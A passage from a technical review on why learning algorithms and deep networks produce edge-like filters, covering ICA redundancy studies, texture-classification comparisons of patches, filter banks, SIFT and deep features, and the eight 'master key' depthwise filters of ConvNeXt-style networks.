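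Photographs must be much easier to learn from than these artificial data. Bell and Sejnowski learned edges from 17,595 patches of 144 pixels, which is fewer than d² (20,736) and far fewer than d³ (about 3 million). The comparison is rough because they used a different algorithm and the constants are unknown, but Ricci and colleagues found a similar result with FastICA on ImageNet patches. It made no progress with 2d patches but succeeded with 2d². They ruled out skewed responses as the reason, because the usual functions G ignore skew. Replacing ν with a long-tailed Laplace variable did not change the scaling, although it increased random fluctuations, which may help. They prefer the explanation that photographs are very strongly non-Gaussian. The average fourth power of the responses was more than twice as large along Gabor filters as along random directions, compared with exactly twice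 for the Laplace version of the artificial data. This explanation is tentative because the estimates still changed with patch width.

### How much orientation helps a code

If edges matter because they make responses more nearly independent, a code of edge filters should be much less redundant than a code of other whitening filters. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) measured the difference on about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels in the journal version of their work. They measured redundancy as multi-information, the number of bits needed to store all the filter outputs separately minus the number needed to store them jointly.

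Whitening with a random rotation lowered the multi-information by 4.07 bits per component for colour patches and 3.13 for grey ones. The oriented ICA filters lowered it by a further 0.13 and 0.08 bits. The filters' orientation and localisation therefore account for only 3.20% of the total reduction for colour patches and 2.39% for grey ones. Larger patches did not increase this share.

A second comparison was even less favourable to edges. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted a model that uses only the length of the whitened patch vector, which measures the patch's overall contrast. This model has two adjustable numbers, while the ICA model for colour patches has more than 10,000, but it predicted new patches better. It scored 1.67 bits per component against 1.78 for ICA on colour patches, and 1.65 against 1.85 on grey ones, where lower is better. Rotating the filters does not change the vector's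 length, so the shape of the filters does not affect this model's predictions.

Variation in contrast alone can produce sparse responses. Suppose patches are Gaussian noise, with variance 0.5 in 90% of them and 5.5 in the other 10%. The average variance is 1, and every filter, whatever its shape, responds with an excess kurtosis of 6.75. Real photographs also have large areas of low contrast and a few areas of high contrast, where many filters respond strongly at once. Eichhorn and colleagues confirmed that ICA outputs are not independent by shuffling each output separately among the patches. Shuffling would have made no difference to independent outputs, but it changed the responses of randomly rotated filters from a Laplace distribution to one very close to Gaussian.

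Another test measured how well a code preserves the pixels when its outputs are rounded. Principal components needed up to 1 bit less per component than ICA to reach the same error. ICA filters are not at right angles to each other, so converting their outputs back to pixels amplifies the rounding errors.

### Replies and rival estimates

Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski had reported much larger gains from ICA, more than 100% on the same colour photographs and about 20% on grey images. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce this and calculated that the kurtosis values in that study, all below 20, would allow a gain of 15% at most. They also discuss an estimate by Chandler and Field in which the structure beyond pairwise correlations is larger than the correlations themselves. This estimate and the small gain from ICA can both be right, because a photograph may contain plenty of such structure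 without linear edge filters capturing much of it.

Kellner and Wachtler (2013), in *A distributed code for color in natural scenes*, passed the images through a model of the retina, with centre-surround filters, separate channels for positive and negative responses, and a logarithm, then ran an adapted version of Eichhorn and colleagues' program. On this input, ICA, which learns edges, predicted patches better than a random rotation did by 0.42 bits per component, compared with 0.24 for the contrast model and 0.05 for principal components.

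The relative size of the gain is unclear. Kellner and Wachtler report a 0.42 percent reduction in multi-information, or 0.46 bits in absolute terms. This implies a total of about 110 bits per component, which is hardly possible, so they probably meant a fraction of 0.42, or 42%. They also had to use a different entropy estimator, and their retina model had already removed much of the correlation between pixels, which makes any further gain look larger. Their reply does show that the contrast model's better result depends on how the images are prepared.

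Combining oriented filters with a step that divides out contrast improves the code little more than the contrast step does without orientation. Eichhorn and colleagues mention preliminary results in which the combination improved the code by about 10%, and the contrast step without orientation was only 2% worse.

A gain of 3% is still enough to explain why ICA learns edges. All the whitening filter banks remove correlations equally well, so an algorithm that minimises dependence can only choose between them by the small differences that remain, and these favour edges. The gain is a much weaker explanation of why the brain has oriented cells, since such a small benefit would be a poor reason to have them. Eichhorn and colleagues also think orientation is unlikely to play a critical role in reducing redundancy when a code includes a step that adjusts for contrast. In their 2008 preprint, they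 suggest testing other purposes, such as working out the three-dimensional shape of objects.

### What theory has not yet explained

Nobody has joined the two lines of theory into an account of how a deep network learns its edges. The simple network of Chowers and Weiss learns the right mix of frequencies but only a single filter. Ricci and colleagues assume a hidden direction and prove how fast an algorithm finds it, but their theorems don't explain why that direction would be an edge. They name two open problems: extending the analysis to several hidden directions, and inventing artificial data from which an algorithm would learn localised, oriented filters. Without such data, it is hard to tell which features of photographs are essential to learning these filters, because sharp borders, objects that hide one another and uneven contrast occur together.

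The theories also predict the variety of filters less well than their typical shape. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) compares the orientation tuning of 500 learned templates with recordings from macaques. Most of the templates are sharply tuned, whereas the monkeys' cells range fairly evenly from sharply to broadly tuned. According to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* (2016), Dario Ringach similarly found important differences between ICA components and the receptive fields of simple cells in macaques.

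## Learned patches, filter banks and SIFT tested on the same tasks

A learned template can look just like a Gabor filter and still be no more useful than the alternatives. Researchers can measure its usefulness by changing only the local features of a system and comparing the accuracy. This kind of test is common in texture classification because the standard pipeline accepts almost any description of a small patch.

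### From bars and spots to textons

A texture classifier identifies the material in a photograph of a surface, such as linen or cork. It can do this by counting how often each kind of patch occurs, ignoring where the patches lie. In the early 1980s the vision researcher Béla Julesz used the word "textons" for the basic elements of texture, such as bars, blobs, crossings and line endings. He never defined the term rigorously, according to *From BoW to CNN* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of texture research. Leung and Malik later made the term usable in a program by defining a texton as the centre of a cluster of filter responses.

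Their bank has 48 filters. Of these, 36 are first and second Gaussian derivatives, which respond to edges and bars, at six orientations and three scales. The other 12 are round (eight spots with a surround and four plain blurs). Applying the whole bank at one pixel gives a list of 48 numbers. K-means clusters such lists from the training images, and the program then labels every pixel of a new image with the nearest texton. The histogram of these labels describes the image. To classify it, the program finds the training image with the most similar histogram, usually by the χ² distance

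Σᵢ (hᵢ − gᵢ)²/(hᵢ + gᵢ)

where hᵢ and gᵢ are the shares of texton i in the two images. The division gives rare textons more weight. A change from 1% to 2% adds about 20 times as much to the distance as a change from 30% to 31%.

A later bank, MR8, contains an edge filter and a bar filter, each at three scales and six orientations, and two round filters. For the edge and bar filters, it keeps only the strongest response across the six orientations at each scale. With the responses of the two round filters, this gives eight numbers that barely change when the texture rotates.

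Varma and Zisserman (2003), in *Texture Classification*, built textons from raw patches instead of filter responses. The smallest patches were 3 by 3 pixels, so each pixel was described by its own brightness and that of its eight neighbours. These patches classified textures better than filter banks with large windows. In a longer study, *A Statistical Approach To Material Classification Using Image Patch Exemplars*, Varma and Zisserman (2009) found that patches also did better than filter banks covering the same neighbourhood.

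In *Texton-based Texture Classification*, Van der Maaten and Postma (2007) repeated the patch experiment on CUReT, a collection of 61 materials photographed from many viewpoints. They used ten textons per material and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Patches of 3 by 3 pixels gave 97.4% accuracy and patches of 6 by 6 gave 98.2%, similar to Varma and Zisserman's scores.

### What filtering throws away

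A filter bank calculates its responses from the patch, so it can't add any information to it. It can lose some, though. Call the patch x and put the filters into the rows of a matrix F, so that the responses are Fx. K-means then measures the distance between two patches x and y as

‖Fx − Fy‖² = (x − y)ᵀ FᵀF (x − y)

Like whitening, this changes how much each kind of difference counts. Any difference that F maps to zero doesn't count at all. For example, suppose the bank consists of the upright Sobel kernel and the same kernel on its side. Both have a weight of zero in the middle, so a black 3 by 3 patch with a white centre pixel gives responses of 0 and 0, the same as a plain black patch. No clustering algorithm can separate the two patches from these responses, although k-means on the raw pixels can.

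Van der Maaten and Postma list three further disadvantages of large filters that Varma and Zisserman suggested. The Gaussian window blurs fine detail, the wide filters locate edges less exactly, and they fit into an image at fewer positions. A 50 by 50 filter fits into a 200 by 200 image at 22,801 positions, while a 3 by 3 patch fits at 39,204, so the patches give a better estimate of the histogram.

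If lost information is the main problem, small filters that preserve all the information should do as well as patches. Van der Maaten and Postma tested filters of this kind, the complex wavelet transform. These filters resemble Gabor filters at six orientations, but the original patch can be reconstructed from their responses. With 4 by 4 patches, the error rate was 2.6% for wavelets and 2.1% for raw pixels. With 8 by 8 patches, it was 1.8% for wavelets and 1.9% for raw pixels. Both differences are about as large as the variation between test runs or smaller, so the oriented filters had no clear effect on accuracy.

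### Textures that turn

Van der Maaten and Postma then trained the classifiers on upright textures and tested them on the same textures turned 90 degrees. The table gives error rates for 8 by 8 patches.

| Description of the patch | Upright | Turned 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 1.9% | 69.7% |
| Complex wavelets | 1.8% | 65.5% |
| Spin images | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| Polar Fourier features | 2.4% | 2.5% |

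A spin image records how brightness is distributed at each distance from the centre of the patch. It ignores direction, which makes it somewhat less accurate on upright textures. Polar Fourier features lose less accuracy. They divide the patch into rings around its centre and describe each ring by the strengths of the waves in it. Turning the patch moves the values around the ring but leaves those strengths unchanged.

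Raw patches of 3 by 3 pixels failed too, with an error rate of 53.7%, because comparing patches pixel by pixel does not account for rotation. Varma and Zisserman's result therefore holds for textures that keep the orientation they had in training. The experiment did not include MR8, whose designers accounted for rotation by keeping only the strongest response across orientations.

Tolerance to rotation hurts recognition when direction is part of what the classifier has to recognise. Liu and colleagues report that Zhang and co-workers, who compared many descriptors on textures and objects, advised building in only as much tolerance as the task requires.

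### Eight differences and two ways to count them

In *A Framework for Analyzing Texture Descriptors*, Ahonen and Pietikäinen (2008) separated the choice of filters from the method of sorting their responses into bins. Most studies change both together. To make the test hard, they trained on only one of the four samples of each of the 11 materials in the KTH-TIPS2 collection.

Their smallest bank has eight filters of 3 by 3 pixels, each of which subtracts the central pixel from a point on a circle around it. To sort the responses, they compared a codebook learned by k-means with a fixed rule that replaces each response with 1 if it is zero or more and 0 otherwise. With eight filters, the fixed rule gives 2⁸ = 256 possible codes. These filters and the fixed rule together make up the local binary pattern (LBP), a popular hand-designed texture descriptor.

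| Filter bank | Window | Filters | Learned codebook | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local differences | 3 × 3 | 8 | 56.2% | 53.2% |
| Small Gabor bank | 7 × 7 | 8 | 48.7% | 38.3% |
| Large Gabor bank | 49 × 49 | 48 | 52.5% | – |
| MR8 | 49 × 49 | 38 | 47.1% | 49.8% |

The smallest filters gave the best accuracy with either method. Their eight responses determine the 3 by 3 patch except for its overall brightness, so they are nearly equivalent to the raw patch. The small Gabor bank reduces 49 pixels to eight numbers and loses much more information.

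Replacing fixed bins with learned codes raised accuracy by three points for local differences and by ten for the small Gabor bank, but lowered it by almost three for MR8, so learning the bins does not always help. The codebook column also has a small advantage because it lists the best result over several codebook sizes. Fixed bins were faster, with local differences and thresholds taking 0.04 seconds to label a 256 by 256 image on a computer of the time, compared with 10.98 seconds for the large Gabor bank and a codebook.

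In *Texture Classification with a Dictionary of Basic Image Features*, Crosier and Griffin (2008) defended filter banks by changing how the filter responses were grouped. They sorted the responses into a small set of geometric categories fixed in advance, without clustering or using the images to be classified. This gave the best results they knew of on two texture collections and close to the best on CUReT, with a simpler classifier than competing methods used. Some of the weakness attributed to the filters may therefore have come from the clustering.

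### Harder pictures reverse the ranking

By then CUReT could no longer separate good methods from very good ones. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015), in *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*, collected 5,640 pictures from the web and sorted them under 47 words such as "banded", "freckled" and "zigzagged". The pictures under one word can show different objects, so a classifier can't succeed by memorizing a particular piece of cloth. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

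They ran nine kinds of local feature through the same pipeline, with 4,096 clusters for each. They also varied the kernel, the function the final classifier uses to compare two histograms. One kernel in the table is linear, which is a dot product, and the other is an exponential function of the χ² distance.

| Local feature | Numbers per patch | Linear kernel | Exponential χ² kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
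| Raw patch, 3 × 3 | 9 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Raw patch, 7 × 7 | 49 | 20.7% | 37.9% |
| MR8 | 8 | 20.8% | 34.3% |
| Leung and Malik's bank | 48 | 26.7% | 44.0% |
| SIFT | 128 | 45.2% | 52.3% |
| VGG-M, last convolutional layer | 512 | 55.9% | 61.2% |
| VGG-VD, last convolutional layer | 512 | 64.1% | 68.8% |

The deep networks VGG-M and VGG-VD, trained on ImageNet, outperformed all the hand-designed features, and SIFT outperformed all the filter banks and patches. Raw patches did much worse than Leung and Malik's filter bank, even though patches had done well enough on CUReT to make filter banks seem unnecessary. Cimpoi and colleagues conclude that such simple features can't compete on harder tasks.

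With the χ² kernel, raw patches of 7 by 7 pixels still did slightly better than MR8, but with the linear kernel the two did equally well. MR8 also scored about ten points lower than Leung and Malik's bank, although both consist mainly of edge and bar filters. The most likely reason is that MR8 discards the orientation of its strongest response, and words like "banded" and "zigzagged" depend on how directions are arranged.

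SIFT's lead over the patches comes from more than its gradients. In this experiment each SIFT descriptor covered 40 by 40 pixels, while the larger patch covered 7 by 7, and SIFT also pools its gradients over cells. Window size can't be the whole explanation, since the MR8 filters in Ahonen and Pietikäinen's test were even larger. But this comparison didn't test SIFT and raw patches at the same window size, so the table can't show how much gradients, pooling and window size each contributed.

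How local features are pooled matters as much as many of the differences between the features themselves. Cimpoi and colleagues replaced the histogram with a Fisher vector, which records both which clusters a patch belongs to and how the patches in each cluster differ from its centre. This raised SIFT's accuracy on the 47 words from 49.0% to 58.6%. VGG-M reached 58.7% when applied in the usual way for a new task, using the output of a layer near the network's end, and 66.8% with a Fisher vector on its convolutional features.

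SIFT did less well on photographs of everyday objects. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test, SIFT with a Fisher vector had a mean average precision (a score that rewards ranking the right pictures first) of 59.9%, while VGG-M with its usual final layers reached 76.8%. SIFT thus compared best with the learned network on textures, where counting local gradients captures much of what defines a class.

These scores are now out of date. Liu and colleagues date the turning point to 2012, when a deep network set a record for image classification, and since then most texture research has also used learned deep features. The older comparisons are still useful because readers can see which part of the pipeline changed.

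### Matching one patch at a time

Matching keypoints, the task Lowe designed SIFT for, is a stricter test of a descriptor because a single patch has to be recognisable after a change in viewpoint and lighting. A texture histogram averages over thousands of patches, so an occasional bad label hardly matters.

Osendorfer, Bayer and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for low-level Local Image Descriptors*, tested whether a system could learn to do this without labels. They used more than 1.5 million patches from photographs of the Statue of Liberty, Notre Dame and Half Dome, a cliff in Yosemite. The patches lie around keypoints found with differences of Gaussians and had already been corrected for scale and orientation. Three-dimensional models of the scenes establish which patches show the same point. The error rate for each descriptor is the share of false pairs that pass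 when the distance threshold is set so that 95% of the true pairs pass.

The learners were three versions of the restricted Boltzmann machine, trained on patches reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. The first is a plain one and the second adds a sparsity penalty. In the third, the mean-covariance version, the descriptor of a patch v is

D(v) = σ(Pᵀ(Cᵀv)² + c)

where the columns of C are filters, P combines groups of their squared responses, c is a list of constants and σ is the logistic function. Squaring makes an edge and its reversed copy equivalent, and the sums resemble the pooling in SIFT's cells.

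| Descriptor | Training scenes | Liberty | Notre Dame | Half Dome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | none | 28.1% | 20.9% | 24.7% |
| Plain machine | all three | 48.7% | 33.5% | 42.1% |
| Sparse machine | all three | 37.5% | 26.6% | 33.6% |
| Mean-covariance machine | all three | 30.8% | 24.8% | 33.3% |
| Mean-covariance machine | Half Dome | 31.2% | 22.3% | 25.7% |

The mean-covariance machine came within a few points of SIFT when trained on Half Dome, but no version beat SIFT on any scene. Osendorfer and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair for the last row but overstates the others. The most informative result is that, of the three machines that learned filters from the same kind of patches, the one that squared and combined its filter responses did best. Adding the descriptor's optional second part, units that respond directly to brightness, made the results worse.

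Comparing raw pixels gives an error rate of at least 48% on these patches, even after normalisation. On an older and easier collection by the same creators, the rate was 20% for pixels and 6% for SIFT. Both error rates are higher on the newer pairs because they contain stronger perspective distortion, but SIFT's is still much lower. Lowe rejected pixel comparison because of this sensitivity to distortion, which also explains how raw patches can do so well on CUReT and so badly here.

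SIFT also performs better than some other hand-designed descriptors. On the three scenes, SURF, which is shorter at 64 numbers, had error rates between 43.5% and 54.0%, and the binary descriptor BRIEF had rates between 54.5% and 59.1%. A learned method reported to beat "hand-designed descriptors" may therefore have beaten only these two and not SIFT.

Training with labels made a much larger difference. BinBoost, a descriptor trained on pairs of patches marked as matching or not matching, stores each patch in only 64 bits. On scenes it had not trained on, its error rates were 20.4% to 21.6% for Liberty, 14.5% to 16.9% for Notre Dame and 18.9% to 22.8% for Half Dome. SIFT's rates in that comparison were 31.7%, 22.8% and 25.6%. BinBoost uses image gradients, as SIFT does, and its advantage comes from learning which gradients to combine and where, without needing a new kind of edge detector.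 The unsupervised machine's 64-bit version did worse than SIFT on all three scenes, with an error rate above 50% on Half Dome.

### Random filters under learned textons

These comparisons leave open whether the shape of a learned template matters, because a template with no sensible shape might have done just as well. *Texture classification from random features* (2012) tested this on textures by replacing the pixels of each patch with a small set of random weighted sums and then building textons as usual. This gave higher accuracy than raw patches, a more elaborate patch method, MR8 and LBP on three texture collections, including CUReT.

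Random filters tend to roughly preserve the distances between patches, which helps explain this result. Suppose R is a matrix with m rows of independent random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. For any two patches x and y, the average of ‖Rx − Ry‖² over all such matrices is exactly ‖x − y‖², and its typical relative error is √(2/m), or about 20% with 50 random filters. K-means therefore works with nearly the same distances as it would on raw pixels. A designed bank like MR8 changes these distances much more.

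This calculation explains why random filters can match raw patches, but not why they would beat them. *Texture classification from random features* attributes the advantage to the sparse structure of texture images. *Sorted Random Projections for Robust Texture Classification* (2011) used a related method, with a sorting step to handle rotation, and reached 99.37% on CUReT. It also used a support vector machine, a stronger classifier than nearest neighbour, which may explain part of its lead over the earlier patch results.

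These experiments used random filters, but an algorithm still produced the textons by clustering the filter responses. The results are evidence against the need for carefully designed filters, but they do not show whether the textons have to be learned.

### Designed filters under random prototypes

Thomure, Mitchell and Kenyon (2013), in *On the Role of Shape Prototypes in Hierarchical Models of Vision*, randomised the other stage. Their network begins with fixed Gabor filters at four orientations and keeps the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. A second layer compares 7 by 7 blocks of these responses with stored prototypes:

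response = exp(−5 ‖x − p‖²)

The network keeps the best match for each prototype across all positions and scales, and a linear classifier uses these matches to classify the image. Researchers had credited much of the success of such networks to the prototypes, which they thought formed a dictionary of useful shapes.

Prototypes in these networks are usually "imprinted", meaning copied from the first layer's responses at random places in training images. Thomure and colleagues compared 4,075 imprinted prototypes with 4,075 "shape-free" ones, whose entries were random numbers between 0 and 1. They also adjusted the inputs so that a strong response at one orientation weakened the others, and scaled inputs and prototypes to a fixed length. One task was to tell cars from planes, and the other was to tell two faces apart. The objects appeared against natural backgrounds, at seven levels of variation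 in position, size and viewing angle.

Random and imprinted prototypes performed almost identically at every level. Thomure and colleagues first suspected that any set of 4,075 prototypes might be large enough to work, so they tested sets as small as ten, and the results remained similar. Next they trained classifiers on one prototype at a time, in case random prototypes were useful only in groups. The best single random prototypes were about as good as the best single imprinted ones.

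A last possibility was that some random prototypes had useful shapes by chance. To check, Thomure and colleagues found the image patches that best matched the five most successful prototypes of each kind in the face task. The imprinted prototypes responded to recognisable parts of faces. The patches that matched the random prototypes had no obvious shape in common, but those prototypes separated the faces equally well.

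The presence of face parts in the imprinted network doesn't show that it recognises faces because of them, since the random network reached comparable accuracy without them. The imprinted network may still use its face parts, because two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a network can do without oriented edges, because both versions kept the Gabor filters. The imprinted prototypes were copies of single patches that no algorithm had averaged or optimised. Templates trained to separate the classes might have beaten both kinds of prototype, particularly on a task with more than two categories. Thomure and colleagues leave open which tasks learned shapes would help with.

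Each stage therefore needs its own baseline to show whether it improves accuracy. If k-means centroids do better than copied patches under the same encoding, the averaging has helped. If copied patches do better than random patches with the same average strength at each spatial frequency, the shapes in the photographs have helped. Comparing learned patches only with Gabor filters or SIFT can't separate these effects.

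## Filters of trained deep networks, measured and replaced

Researchers can measure the filters of a trained deep network, replace them with designed ones and retrain the remaining weights. The best-known filters are in the first layer of AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, by Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, cites AlexNet for the observation that first layers learn filters resembling Gabor functions or blobs of colour. AlexNet learned its first-layer filters from more than a million labelled photographs. Each filter is 11 by 11 pixels, large enough for several stripes. Networks trained under other conditions can have quite different first layers.

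### First layers without Gabor filters

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained a small network with three convolutional layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. To score a first-layer filter, Leutenegger split it into waves with a Fourier transform and divided the strength of the strongest wave by the average strength. The filters averaged 1.99 ± 0.52 after ordinary training and 1.73 ± 0.45 in an untrained network. Three learning rules meant to be closer to biology gave averages from 1.73 to 1.82. (A later revision note warns that the paper's headline result, about similarity to brain recordings, is not robust. The filter scores do not depend on it.)

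The score is a coarse measure of how Gabor-like a filter is. A Gabor filter concentrates its energy around one frequency, but so does a uniform patch, whose frequency is zero. On a 3 by 3 grid, the Sobel kernel scores 3 and a uniform patch scores 9, unless the program subtracts the mean first. Looking at the filters is also inconclusive. Leutenegger describes them as colour-opponent patches, which set one colour against another, but describes the untrained network's filters the same way. Random weights in three colour channels can easily look colour-opponent on such a small grid.

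Filter size and image resolution probably explain much of the difference from AlexNet. The finest wave on a pixel grid has a period of two pixels, so a 3 by 3 filter can fit at most one and a half periods, compared with five and a half in AlexNet's filters. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a wing or ear may take up only a few pixels, so even a coarse contrast between two colours is useful.

Networks with larger filters, trained on larger photographs, do not always learn Gabor filters. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet and found mostly noisy, fine-grained patterns in its first layer. They trained a second copy on the same photographs but replaced the labels with the outputs of a teacher network, which had learned from event-camera recordings of ImageNet. An event camera registers only changes in brightness, so its recordings emphasise edges.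 The second copy's first layer contained smooth single-colour filters, colour-opponent filters and Gabor-like filters.

Both copies were trained on ordinary photographs, so the difference seems to come from what they were trained to predict. But the copy with the smoother filters reached only 53.5% accuracy on ImageNet, while the copy trained on labels reached 73.9%. A third copy, trained on a mixture of labels and teacher outputs, reached 69.7%, and its filters stayed close to those of the ordinary network by two measures of smoothness. A Gabor-like first layer is therefore not a sign of a better classifier. Kihara and colleagues also stretched every printed filter to full contrast, which makes a filter with almost no weight look as busy as a strong one.

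### One filter per channel

Beyond the first layer, ordinary convolutional filters are hard to interpret as pictures. Each output channel has a separate grid of weights for every input channel, and the network adds up the results. A layer with 96 input and 96 output channels and 7 by 7 filters has 9,216 such grids, or 451,584 weights.

A depthwise layer has one filter per channel. A pointwise layer then mixes the channels by taking weighted sums at each position separately. For 96 channels, the depthwise layer needs 4,704 weights and the pointwise layer 9,216, for a total of 13,920. Only the 96 depthwise filters compare neighbouring positions, and each can be printed as a single grey picture, however deep the layer.

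ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that competes with transformer networks, uses 7 by 7 depthwise filters in this way. The "Tiny" size of its second version, ConvNeXt V2, has 6,624 of them. None acts on pixels directly, because an ordinary convolution first condenses each 4 by 4 block of the image into 96 channels. Further ordinary convolutions shrink the map between stages, so adjacent filter weights apply to positions 4 image pixels apart in the first stage and 32 in the last. A derivative filter in a late layer responds when some learned feature is stronger on one side than on the other, so it is an edge detector only by analogy.

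These filters are similar across networks. In an earlier study, Babaiee and co-workers clustered millions of trained depthwise filters and found that most fell into a few groups resembling Gaussians, differences of Gaussians and their derivatives. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) reports that these groups covered more than 90% of the filters in ConvNeXt and more than 95% of those in ConvNeXt V2.

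### Moving filters between networks

The clusters led to the hypothesis that depthwise filters tend towards the same general-purpose sets regardless of task, data or architecture. To test it, Babaiee and colleagues copied the depthwise filters from one trained network into another, froze them and trained the rest of the second network.

When ImageNet was split into man-made and natural objects, a ConvNeXt trained on the natural half reached 86.9% accuracy both with its own filters and with frozen filters learned on the man-made half. Using only the filters of the first three layers, repeated throughout the network, also gave 86.9%. Shuffling the filters across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%.

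Filters learned from unrelated photographs could work better than filters learned from the task's own pictures. A small ConvNeXt trained to recognise cat and dog breeds from about 4,000 pictures reached 52.4% accuracy with frozen filters from an earlier run on the same pictures. It reached 61.9% with filters from a network trained on 75,000 pictures of food, and 55.5% with filters from HorNet, a network with quite different building blocks that was also trained on food pictures. In general, filters from larger collections worked better, whatever the pictures showed.

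The pointwise weights did not transfer well. On the food pictures, a network with frozen pointwise weights reached 63.6%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training, even though the frozen weights came from a network trained on the same pictures. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that freezing the pointwise layers makes the remaining weights hard to train, so the result does not prove that pointwise weights are specific to a task.

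### From thousands of filters to eight

In the 2025 study, Babaiee and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of filters that could replace all the depthwise filters. They collected the 7 by 7 filters of publicly available networks, subtracted each filter's mean and scaled the result to length 1. They trained an autoencoder to compress every filter into a single number between 0 and 1 and to reconstruct the filter from that number. Decoding fifty evenly spaced numbers gave fifty candidate filters.

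They then replaced each trained filter f with the closest version of a candidate f′:

f ≈ a f′ + b

Because f′ has mean 0 and length 1, the best a is the dot product f·f′ and the best b is the mean of f. A negative a reverses the candidate's contrast, so one candidate can replace both a pattern and its negative.

To shorten the list, they dropped candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left and fell sharply below eight. A second search among new candidates close to the ten best produced the eight "master key filters". The table gives ImageNet accuracy after the filters were replaced, without retraining.

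| Network | Depthwise filters | Original | 50 candidates | 8 selected | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 76.0% | 0.96% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 81.3% | 78.1% | 1.0% |

The search selected the eight filters by their accuracy in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, so the HorNet rows are the fairer test. The filters also work in that different architecture, with a loss of five or six points of accuracy.

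Training the other weights around the frozen filters recovered most of the lost accuracy. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7%, and HorNet Tiny reached 81.8%, half a point below the original. The frozen filters clearly helped on small datasets. They raised the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt trained on the cats and dogs from 36.3% to 66.4%, and of one trained on 2,040 pictures of flowers from 66.0% to 77.7%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they lowered accuracy slightly, from 96.9% to 96.3%.

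### The eight shapes as designed filters

If the eight filters are really Gaussians and derivatives, formulas should be able to replace them. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, tried this with a version of the Gaussian made for pixel grids. Along one row, its weight at n steps from the centre is

T(n; σ) = exp(−σ²) Iₙ(σ²)

where Iₙ is a standard function called the modified Bessel function. For σ = 0.6, a typical width for these filters, the weights are 0.72 in the centre, 0.13 one step away and 0.01 two steps away, which is a very slight blur. All eight designed filters build on it.

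| Filter | Designed version | Copies in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | slight blur, then the difference between the centre and its neighbour above, below, left or right | 674 |
| 5 | wider blur, then the difference between the left and right neighbours | 154 |
| 6 | wider blur, then the difference between the upper and lower neighbours | 705 |
| 7 | sharpening | 915 |
| 8 | slight blur only | 4,176 |

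The sharpening filter adds to each value about 2.1 times the difference between it and the mean of its four neighbours, with both taken from a slightly blurred map.

Lindeberg and colleagues fitted the widths of the designed filters in six ways. Their best method matched how far the weights of the learned and designed filters spread from the centre. When the resulting filters replaced all 6,624 learned ones without retraining, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 65.7% accuracy. The other five methods gave 61.0% to 64.0%. Four of them minimised the difference between corresponding weights, so the closest match in weights did not give the highest accuracy.

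The 65.7% is also 11 points below the result for the eight learned filters. Lindeberg and colleagues describe the fit as far from perfect, and the weights that Babaiee and colleagues printed show one reason. A true difference between neighbours has two main weights of equal size and opposite sign. In filters 1 to 4, the positive weight is roughly two to four times as large as the main negative one. The most lopsided filter has weights of 0.94 and −0.23, so it is closer to copying the neighbouring value than to taking a difference. Readers could easily miss this imbalance in the printed filter, which looks like a bright square next to a dark one.

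Training made up for nearly all of the mismatch. Each figure below is the average of three runs.

| Depthwise filters | ImageNet accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 6,624 trained filters | 82.79% ± 0.09 |
| Eight learned filters, frozen | 82.70% ± 0.02 |
| Eight designed filters, frozen | 82.55% ± 0.03 |
| Eight designed shapes with trainable widths | 82.61% ± 0.06 |

Using designed filters lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, or roughly 125 of the 50,000 test images. The gap between the first two rows is about as large as the variation between runs. Letting the network adjust the widths hardly helped, which suggests that the rest of the network adapts to whatever slight blur it gets.

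### Any direction from two derivatives

All six derivative filters are horizontal or vertical, although photographs contain edges at every angle. As with Gaussian derivatives in general, a horizontal and a vertical one combine into any other direction, with the cosine and sine of the angle as weights. An edge filter at 30 degrees, for example, needs 0.87 times the horizontal derivative plus 0.5 times the vertical one. The pointwise layer can take such weighted sums, but there is a complication. Each depthwise filter acts on a different channel, so the layer computes

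0.87 · ∂ₓ(channel 1) + 0.5 · ∂_y(channel 2)

This is a derivative at 30 degrees only if both channels contain the same feature map. Lindeberg and colleagues therefore apply this rule to the whole population of filters, not to individual ones. An earlier pointwise layer could produce two similar channels, but Lindeberg and colleagues did not check whether this happens in trained networks.

The one-sided differences can also be combined into edge and line filters. In one row, the difference towards the right has the weights (0, −1, 1) and the difference from the left has (−1, 1, 0). Half their sum is the edge filter (−½, 0, ½), and the first minus the second is the line filter (1, −2, 1). Line filters at oblique angles would also need a mixed derivative, in x and then in y, which is not among the eight filters. Lindeberg and colleagues proposed it as a ninth but did not test it.

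### Blurs outnumber edge detectors

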